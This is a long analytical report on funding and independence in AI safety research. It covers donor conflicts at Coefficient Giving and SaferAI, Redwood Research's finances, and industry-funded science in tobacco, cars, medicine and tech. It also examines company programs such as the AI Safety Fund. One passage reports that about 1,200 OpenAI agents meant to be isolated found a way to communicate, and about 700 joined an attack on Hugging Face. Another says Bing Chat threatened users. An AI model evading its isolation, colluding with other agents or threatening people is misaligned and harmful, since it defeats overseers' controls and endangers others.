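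Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires employees who investigate grants to list their relevant relationships, including those with family, close friends, mentors and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then inform the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or have the employee withdraw. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* goes too far in claiming that no mechanism guards against Karnofsky's influence, because an investigator who was his close friend would have to disclose the friendship before handling a related grant. But the published rules deal with employees' conflicts and don't mention the donors' holdings.

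Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Its donor base is also widening, and money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Whether this makes Coefficient more independent depends on where the new donors' wealth comes from, and Smith describes it as a favorite of Anthropic executives.

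### Jaan Tallinn and the ratings of AI companies

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invests in AI companies and pays for research on their safety. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019, and is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores 12 AI companies on their safety practices.

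An early investor in Anthropic is therefore paying for SaferAI's ratings, which compare Anthropic with its rivals. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings. SaferAI has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has lowered its score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The downgrades are good evidence against simple favoritism. They are weaker evidence that the ranking is fair, and the ranking probably matters more to an investor than the score because customers and regulators compare companies with each other. SaferAI publishes its method, so a group with no AI investors behind it could score the same companies on the same 65 criteria and see whether Anthropic still came first.

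### The $40 billion estimate

In September 2026, Berger estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to US philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all US giving. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the two listings to create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10 percent of that each year gives $37 billion, while spending 5 percent would give $18.5 billion.

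Anthropic has since gone public, but OpenAI hasn't. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate from the first day of trading that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth $156 billion. The estimate covered the company's Public Benefit Fund, the shares its employees had pledged and the company's match, but not the founders' pledge. Two trading days later, the share price had dropped from about $95 to $87.64 and the commitments were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is six times what Coefficient expected to give in all of 2026.

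Hardly any of this stock can fund safety research yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, where the money can stay for years. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the fund providers Anthropic works with, expects people in AI to give quickly because they can already see its effects, though he has a commercial interest in that being true. Anthropic itself has pledged $50 million through a fund at the San Francisco Foundation, but that money is for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first grants went to groups such as a food bank and a winter shelter.

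How much will go to safety research is uncertain. As a rough guide, about 5 percent of Coefficient's past giving has gone to AI safety. The same share of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, roughly six times what Coefficient has given to the field since 2017. AI company employees may care more about safety than Coefficient's donors did, or they may prefer to fund malaria nets and political campaigns. Even willing donors could have trouble spending that much, because only a few dozen people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, many of them junior, according to a review that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites.

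### Redwood Research and its $36 million grant

Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, has depended heavily on one of these funders, Open Philanthropy, which recommended four early grants totaling $9.42 million and later another $10.7 million to cover 18 months. The table gives Redwood's finances from its tax filings, as collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

| Millions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
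|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.90 | 12.05 | 10.04 | 0.02 |
| Expenses | 2.34 | 12.76 | 12.59 | 2.92 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 11.56 | 10.85 | 8.30 | 6.50 |

US nonprofits generally record an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, even if the money is for several years of work. If a laboratory spends $12 million a year and receives a three-year grant of $36 million, its accounts will show a surplus of $24 million in the first year and a loss of $12 million in each of the next two, although its work and funding are steady. Its reserves, spending and grant end dates are therefore better guides to its financial health than a single year's revenue. Redwood's revenue in 2024 was only $22,060, but at that year's rate of spending it had enough saved for more than two years.

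The drop in spending is more worrying, because expenses fell by more than three-quarters in a year. Four of Redwood's best-paid technical staff left in 2023, before the revenue disappeared. Part of the earlier spending went to Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers that Redwood ran, so research spending probably fell less than total spending. The filings don't show whether Redwood shrank because it expected less money or for some other reason.

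Smith reports that Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Redwood had received almost the same amount from all sources combined from 2021 to 2024. Its 2025 accounts will therefore show unusually high income, and the next ones may again show very little. The grant could give Redwood years of security, depending on how long it has to last, but the laboratory's size may then depend on whether a single funder renews it.

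Redwood's work became widely visible after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices investigating. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, working under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models.

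Berger considers Redwood an example of expertise that "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is probably right, since OpenAI could not have borrowed an experienced outside researcher if nobody had paid for his earlier work. The financial conflict was also unusual, because Coefficient's main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which could have benefited from a harsh report on OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings, but a donor's AI holdings can bias research toward severity as well as leniency.

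### Where influence has been visible

Coefficient openly steers research. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, listed the topics it considered most useful and planned to spend about $40 million on them within five months. In a May 2026 job posting, it described identifying gaps in the field, recruiting founders and creating new organizations to fill them. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. A funder this large would influence the research agenda even if its donors owned no AI company stock.

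Showing that the donors' shares affect these choices is much harder. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, so its publication of the accusation counts slightly in the funder's favor. The refusal proves little, because a funder with no AI shares might also doubt that campaigning for a pause would work. A pattern would be more persuasive, such as Coefficient regularly funding studies of flaws in OpenAI's models but turning down similar proposals about Anthropic's.

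In an October 2025 post, Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem, which is that it provides a large share of the field's philanthropic funding. It asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

Researchers may also hold back criticism without a donor telling them to. This is difficult to detect because there is no record of a study that nobody proposed. After Coefficient declined his $1 million request, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organization, wrote that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was describing pressure to choose fundable topics, not to hide results, and the rejection had given him reason to be disappointed.

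METR has been more explicit about self-restraint, although its concern was access rather than donations. In the Hugging Face report, it acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. A laboratory worried about losing its only large donor could easily make similar judgments, but no grantee of Coefficient or Tallinn appears to have described doing so.

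Falling share prices threaten research budgets in a simpler way, because a donor with less money usually gives less. AI safety suddenly lost funding this way in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's charitable fund had supported the field, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse removed about $32 million a year in grants. Some grantees had to return money. FTX also owned Anthropic stock that it had bought for $500 million. The stock later sold for $884 million, but the proceeds went to FTX's customers rather than to safety researchers.

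Fraud caused that collapse. A fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce what its employees could donate in the future, but it would not force charities to return lawful past donations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That overstates the current dependence, because most of Coefficient's money still comes from a fortune made at Facebook. It could become accurate within a few years if Anthropic's employees and founders supply most of the new funding. A serious AI accident might then cut safety budgets just as the need for research became obvious.

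### Selling shares, longer grants, recusal and more funders

Selling donated shares promptly is the most direct way to protect a safety research budget from one company's fortunes. Providers of donor-advised funds usually do this, so the value of an Anthropic employee's gift can stop depending on the company soon after the fund receives it. The nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake could also sell and announce the sale, so that outsiders would know the conflict of interest had ended.

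But selling can mean giving up large gains. A charity that sold $500 million of Anthropic stock at the February 2026 valuation would have missed a rise to nearly $2 billion by November, before allowing for dilution. Reinvesting in a broad stock-market fund also leaves some exposure to AI, because large technology companies make up much of the market. A sale also leaves a donor's other ties to the company in place, such as the salary and colleagues of a donor who works there.

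Multi-year grants protect researchers from falling share prices and a donor's change of mind, as long as the donor pays in advance. A promise of future payments would not have helped FTX's grantees. With three years of money in the bank, a laboratory could publish a damaging result in the first year without risking next month's salaries. The pressure would return as renewal approached, so a funder could decide on renewal a year or more before the money ran out. The drawback of multi-year grants is that the funder has to keep supporting a project even if it isn't working. Still, few serious research projects fit into six months, and Coordinal's founder described using up his own savings during six-month grant cycles.

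Recusal works well when one employee has a conflict, because a colleague can take over, but every possible reviewer is still spending the donor's money, so it works badly when the donor has the conflict. Coefficient could publish its major donors' AI holdings and let an outside panel decide on grants to groups that evaluate those companies. The panel would need control of a fixed budget, or the donors could still reject its choices. Panelists might be hard to find because the field has so few experienced grantmakers, and many of them know people at Anthropic.

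Adding funders would help most if their wealth came from different sources. Other large safety funders, such as Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the advisory group Longview Philanthropy, support many of the same organizations as Coefficient. Even a $10.9 million AI safety program at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Gifts from Anthropic's employees would give researchers rejected by Coefficient somewhere else to apply. But a fall in the price of Anthropic's stock would reduce the wealth of all of these donors at once, and many have similar views about which risks matter.

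A grantee can also refuse money that would compromise it. METR does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual AI safety network. Smaller laboratories will find this policy hard to copy because they would have to turn down some of the few donors who understand their work.

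## Industry money for outside science: tobacco, car makers and technology companies

A company that wants outside scientists to study its products can pay them directly or fund an intermediary that decides by its own process which researchers get the money. Tobacco companies and car makers both chose intermediaries and recruited respected scientists to advise them. The tobacco industry's council spent decades funding research that mostly did not examine the dangers of smoking. The institute that car makers helped fund checked a study linking air pollution to early death and confirmed its findings.

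### The tobacco industry's research council

The heads of the largest US tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, as evidence mounted that cigarettes cause lung cancer. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies' advertisement promising to put people's health first ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

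The council looked independent because distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board and its grants went to university researchers. By 1986 it had provided more than $130 million in support, and the research it funded had led to nearly 2,600 published papers, much of it sound science.

Most of the money, however, went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Drawing on earlier studies of the industry's internal documents, Abdalla and Abdalla write that the people in charge of funding were usually lawyers. They rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous or nicotine as addictive. They looked for projects that might tie lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds, and otherwise preferred research on the basic biology of cancer.

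An advisory board can do little about this if someone else controls which proposals reach it. Suppose scientists send in 100 proposals and ten concern the harm done by smoking. If the staff remove those ten, the board can rank the other 90 fairly and the council will still fund no research on that harm.

The lawyers could also bypass the board, because the council paid for "special projects" outside its ordinary grant process. In its proposed findings for a racketeering case against the industry, the Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended these projects, the companies approved them and lawyers then administered them. The government won the case in 2006. In her opinion, Judge Gladys Kessler treated the special projects as joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, alongside their efforts to develop expert witnesses. She also found that the companies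 had "suppressed research", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

The grants helped the industry even when the research had nothing to do with cigarettes. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over harm from cigarettes, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

Tobacco companies later used a similar arrangement for secondhand smoke. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, described it at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five companies paid for studies through the Center for Indoor Air Research, some with peer review and some without. By her account, the peer-reviewed projects dealt with questions such as whether carpets give off harmful gases or office plants improve the air. The projects on secondhand smoke,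 which mattered more to the sponsors, were not peer-reviewed, and the industry used them in court.

A 1998 legal settlement dissolved both bodies, and the 2006 ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating them in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. The case against the council is unusually strong because litigation forced the companies to release their files. The council's published papers and the names on its advisory board would not have revealed what the lawyers were doing.

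### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car makers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health. Under a long-standing arrangement, the agency and the industry usually each pay about half of its core budget, though the split may differ in its 2026 accounts.

The two sponsors often want different answers. A finding that exhaust is more harmful than people thought can cost car makers a lot of money, while a finding that it is less harmful can undermine the EPA's rules. Each sponsor therefore has a reason to stop the other from controlling the institute, whereas the tobacco council's sponsors all sold cigarettes. The institute's directors have to be acceptable to both sides, and its first chair was Archibald Cox, a law professor and former Watergate special prosecutor.

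The institute divides its scientific work between two committees of outside experts. The research committee sets priorities, invites proposals, chooses the investigators and follows their progress. The review committee examines the finished reports and writes commentaries on their strengths and weaknesses, but has no part in choosing or supervising the studies. This separation matters because people who chose a project and oversaw it for years may be reluctant to call it a failure.

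The institute then publishes the results together with the commentary. Sponsors can dispute a finding in public but can't block its publication. The institute does not recommend policies.

The best-known test of this design began with the Harvard Six Cities study. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported on 8,111 adults followed for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other differences, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26 percent higher than in the least polluted one. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data when it proposed limits on fine particles, which it made final in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and did not want to hand their records to its critics, so it asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent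 check.

The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked a sample of the original questionnaires and death certificates against the computer files and repeated the main calculation. It found a few errors and calculated a 28 percent difference in death rates. It then tried other statistical methods and tested other explanations. The link with pollution remained, though it was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data sulfur dioxide seemed to account for part of the effect.

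The institute published the result in full in 2000, although it was unwelcome to industries facing tighter limits. That is good evidence that car makers' money did not decide the answer. But the result suited the institute's other sponsor, the EPA, so it is less clear how the institute would have behaved if the original findings had not held up. The team's work also had the same limits as the original research, because checking the calculations can't rule out that people in the dirtier cities differed in some way that nobody had measured.

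The reanalysis also depended on access to health records, which a university held and agreed to share with a group that both sides trusted. If a car company had owned the only records of who had died, the institute's balanced board and separate committees would have been of little use without the company's permission. The institute also relies on its sponsors' contributions rather than an endowment, and the sponsors can stop paying.

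### What medicine has measured

Two histories can show how an intermediary succeeds or fails, but not how often industry money changes research. Medicine has the most data on this. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with those funded by others. Its searches ended in 2015.

| Outcome | Papers in the comparison | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
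|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favor the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies had favorable results, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. (The workshop proceedings give the difference as "about 30 times", apparently a slip for 30 percent.) Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

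Ordinary measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Industry studies did as well as others at assigning patients randomly, and better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A funder who checked only whether a trial followed standard methods would probably have missed the problem.

The review states that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results and conclusions, but sponsors weren't randomly assigned to studies, so the comparison can't prove cause by itself. Companies may be good at choosing drugs that work. They can also choose easy comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of trials in which most of the industry-funded ones tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. A new drug will beat a placebo more often than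 it beats a good competitor, so a company can get a favorable literature without altering any data.

Companies can also leave results unpublished. Bero described 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which were never published. The Health Effects Institute's publication rule prevents this, but it doesn't address questions that are never studied.

The University of Sydney (2018) reports that its researchers found 36 articles, across different fields, on how industry influences which questions researchers ask. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tended to favor products, processes or activities that someone could sell. Seven analyzed companies' internal documents, and ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware of the risk of such influence.

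The review did not combine these into one effect size, and topics are hard to average across fields. A study of projects sponsored by the food industry gives some idea of scale. It found that 40 percent looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, while 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Both subjects are reasonable, but a policymaker who read only these projects would find four times as many on physical activity as on the sponsors' products.

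Comparing topics by sponsor can't show whether the money changed scientists' plans, because a company may fund scientists who already study exercise so they can do more of it. The seven studies of internal documents are better evidence of intent, because they show companies choosing topics to support their legal and policy positions. These studies probably overrepresent the worst behavior, since companies rarely release such documents unless a court makes them.

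*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some researchers found that commercial ties skew university agendas, while others found no significant change. It criticizes both groups for relying on interviews, surveys and case studies, because scientists may not notice what has influenced them.

### Technology companies and university researchers

In a 2021 paper comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the careers of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the professors whose funding they could trace, 52 percent had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 58 percent. The data stop in 2020, so the comparison is now mainly useful as history.

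The funding of many professors couldn't be traced, so the true shares could be much lower or higher. The table shows the range, from the shares if none of the untraced professors had industry ties to the shares if all of them did.

| Group and type of tie | Share of traced professors | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, direct funding | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| All, any financial tie | 84% | 47% | 91% |
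| AI ethics, direct funding | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| AI ethics, any financial tie | 97% | 65% | 98% |

"Any financial tie" includes a student fellowship or internship, perhaps from many years earlier. The ethics group had only 49 people, and the four universities are among the richest in the field. The numbers measure how common the ties were, not whether the money influenced research topics or results. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove intent, because no lawsuit has opened the technology companies' files as happened with tobacco. They also call the analogy imperfect, since most people think technology has done more good than harm.

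A much larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), analyzed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. It used the acknowledgments to identify who funded each one and found that industry had funded about 10 percent.

| Source of funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
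| Public or nonprofit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median industry-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding. The gap looks larger in the study's headline figure, in which 12 percent of industry-funded papers achieved high citation impact, against 4 percent and 2 percent for the other groups. Those percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* for which a group has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each, counting papers from five years. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by that number gives larger groups lower percentages, which makes the medians a fairer comparison.

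There was some sign that industry-funded papers had a narrower focus, though the differences were small. Their ten most cited fields received 77 percent of their citations, compared with 75 percent for papers with other funders and 72 percent for papers with no funder. Industry-funded papers leaned toward work that needs a lot of data and computing power, while the other papers cited more theory.

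The study measures citations and the fields cited, not whether the results were right. It can't show that industry money causes a paper to be cited, because companies may fund scientists who are already famous or provide tools that everyone has to cite. The correlation between the type of funding and citations was only 0.133. The usual way to calculate how much of the variation this explains is to square it, which gives less than 2 percent, not the 13.3 percent that Gnewuch and Ruas give. Their data also end before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and miss any funding that authors left out of their acknowledgments.

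*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Readers could learn of a tie from only 20 percent of the papers. About a third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with such ties, and none disclosed this.

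The study sorted the papers into five subjects. Industry ties were unusually common in papers on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how the platforms work. There was no clear pattern in the other three subjects. One would expect these results if companies preferred studies of their users to studies of their products.

One would also see this if scientists interested in users were more willing to work with companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell these explanations apart, or whether success attracts industry ties or results from them. They also define a tie broadly, so a paper about Twitter can count as tied to industry because one of its authors wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier. But public records miss much of the funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had captured only 14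 percent of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

### Control of data as well as money

Some of the same researchers had argued in October 2025 that studies of funding miss much of the problem, because control of data lets technology companies influence even scientists who take no money from them (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*). Tobacco companies could not stop scientists from counting lung cancer cases, but technology companies generate and hold much of the data that would show whether their products do harm.

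The simplest way for a technology company to control outside research is to withhold its data. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let researchers collect data through automated connections. They later restricted this access, and X told some researchers to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. Scientists who gather data without permission risk a lawsuit, as researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory learned when Facebook objected to their work.

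Access on the company's terms brings other problems. Researchers in the Social Science One program waited almost two years for data from Facebook. They had already produced several papers when it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

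Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election had stronger safeguards. The academics published their plans in advance, and an outside observer watched the project. But Meta had to approve every experiment, and the observer called the result "independence by permission". It later came out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the election. As a result, the researchers were studying a platform with less harmful content than usual.

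Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare how strict Meta's researchers were about different findings. One internal study of benefits to users' well-being accepted results with up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. In the election project, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. That probability was 1.5 percent before the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they were testing and 7.6 percent afterward, so they did not count the result as significant, although it would have met the well-being study's looser standard. The comparison suggests uneven standards, but adjusting for many tests is good practice, and the better criticism is that the well-being study should have been stricter.

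The October 2025 paper argues from selected cases that support its position and doesn't measure results, topics or citations across the whole field. Several of those cases do show how access can change what researchers are able to find, which funding statistics can't show.

AI research depends on companies in a similar way. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language technology and found that 87 used at least one ready-made model. Nearly all of these models came from companies. The study measures citations and reliance, and Aitken and colleagues say it doesn't prove that companies have captured the field. A university laboratory with no corporate grants may still have to use the models companies choose to release.

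Funding outside research does not help when a company withholds information about an incident. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it.

### The case for taking the money

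Industry funding can make a field larger. If companies add $50 million to a field that has $100 million from the government, and steer half of that $50 million toward topics convenient to them, the field still has $25 million more for everything else. This holds only if the government doesn't cut its own support and the best scientists don't all move to the convenient topics.

Industry funding may also let scientists study a wider range of subjects. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more and could study more novel and interesting topics. A scientist whose idea is too practical or too unusual for a government panel may find a company willing to fund it. But companies look for productive scientists, so the higher output may have come before the funding.

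Some projects are possible only with a company's help. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, gives the example of experiments that change what users of a large platform see. Companies also train students and share tools. Meta created PyTorch, a free software library that much of AI research depends on, including research critical of Meta.

Kirkham nevertheless thinks that scientists hold back when a company can withdraw its support, and proposes ways for them to keep the money but depend less on the company. Companies would fund institutions instead of named individuals, and independent reviewers would choose projects without knowing who had applied. Universities would stop treating industry grants as a sign of success. They would also take a large share of each grant for overhead and spend it on subjects companies are unlikely to support.

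Reserving part of each company grant for independent work deals with companies' influence over research agendas more directly than disclosure does. If a company gave a university $1 million to study how people use the company's chatbot, and the university kept 30 percent for independent work, $300,000 would go to research the company might never have chosen. Some companies would probably give less or go elsewhere, so universities would do better to adopt the rule together.

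## AI companies' money for outside safety researchers and evaluators

AI companies support outside safety research with money, computing power and access to their models. Some of the money goes through intermediaries, and some goes directly to researchers the companies choose. A few organizations that test models refuse payment, but they need the companies' permission to do much of their work.

### The AI Safety Fund

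The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2023 it set up the AI Safety Fund, which has received a little over $10 million in total. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from those four companies and from philanthropists including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, the early investor in Anthropic. How much each donor gave is not established. The fund is less than a third the size of Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research.

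The Frontier Model Forum chose an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund with support from an advisory committee that included independent experts, according to its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. In April 2024 the fund made its first grants, to researchers it had approached, for new ways to test what models can do. The second round, an open competition late that year, drew more than 100 proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 winners, who shared more than $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

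Between the call for proposals and the announcement, the AI Safety Fund lost its outside manager, Meridian, which said in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, the companies' own association, now runs the fund. It is unclear how much this affected the choice of winners, since the topics were already fixed and the proposals requested. But the Forum also controls the remaining money, which it plans to spend on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that deal with urgent bottlenecks. The Health Effects Institute's other main sponsor was a regulator, which gave the car makers a counterweight. The AI Safety Fund has philanthropic donors, but all of its corporate donors sell AI.

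The AI Safety Fund would pay only for work on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This early rule limited the research more than any choice among proposals could. It protected the companies' secrets and let grantees start without negotiating for access, but it also excluded research on dangers that appear while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

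Two of the 11 winners, Apollo Research and SecureBio, now evaluate models for companies that paid into the fund. A grant of this size doesn't make either of them dependent on the donors, but the field is small enough that a company's money can reach its own evaluators even through an intermediary.

### OpenAI's money in a government program

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, created the Alignment Project to fund independent alignment research around the world. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to the project on February 19, 2026, Business Today reported. That is about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. A nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant. The other backers include governments, philanthropists and companies.

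OpenAI gave its money after researchers had submitted their proposals and experts had reviewed them. The contribution let the institute fund more of the projects on its existing list. OpenAI wrote that it would not create a new selection process or influence the one in place. This is easy to believe for the first round, because applicants wrote their proposals before OpenAI was a donor and could not have shaped them to please it. Applicants in later rounds will know that OpenAI is a donor, though they will still have to persuade the institute rather than the company.

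Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's share could pay for 5 of the largest or 112 of the smallest. They may also get computing power and expert help. The subjects include complexity theory, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Much of this work suits researchers outside the companies because it needs little or no access to an unreleased model. It also has no obvious customer. Delaney and colleagues found that the companies had published very little on areas such as formal proofs or the interaction of several AI systems.

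The program's weak point is the next funding round, because OpenAI has promised a single sum rather than yearly payments. If OpenAI gave nothing next time and the other donors gave the same as before, the fund would shrink by about a fifth. This would hurt the program but not end it, and no grantee's project would depend on OpenAI's opinion of it.

### Fellowships and a grant for research on children

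In a fellowship, the company chooses which researchers to fund. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers stipends, technical support and the use of OpenAI's models (Waters, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*). OpenAI also names the priority areas, which include overseeing AI agents and preventing severe misuse. Fellows should produce work such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Anthropic runs a similar program that provides funding, mentors and computing power, and its fellows usually make their research public.

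These programs are an inexpensive way into a field that has too few experienced people, and fellows learn from staff who know the models well. But six months is too short for most risky ideas, and many fellows will need a job when the program ends, with the sponsor a likely employer. Even without instruction from the company, a fellow can see that building a useful tool for its engineers may improve their chances of being hired more than writing a paper arguing that its safety plan can't work. OpenAI has not explained how the fellows' findings would affect its products.

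At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a scientific network that studies AI's effects on children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams control their own conclusions and that the network will publish findings even when they are negative or inconclusive. Leaving bad results unpublished is one of the main ways drug companies have made their products look better, and the network would avoid this if its teams keep to the publication terms.

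The terms give less detail about the research questions. OpenAI wants its money to help develop tools that measure both the risks and the opportunities of AI for children. It did not name the teams, divide the money among them or give a timetable. It is also unclear whether the researchers will get any data from ChatGPT. Without that data, a team with full control over its report could still have to rely on surveys of parents, because OpenAI holds the records of what children typed.

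### Paying the people who test the models

OpenAI offers to pay every outside organization that assesses its models, either in cash or in free use of the models, though some decline. No payment depends on the results, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but an evaluator may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose it next year's contract.

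OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. An assessor may use its work for noncommercial research, but it needs OpenAI's written approval to publish, and anything it learns from an unreleased model is confidential. If OpenAI cancels a model because of bad test results, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model stays unreleased, and the assessor could have to keep its most important findings confidential. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

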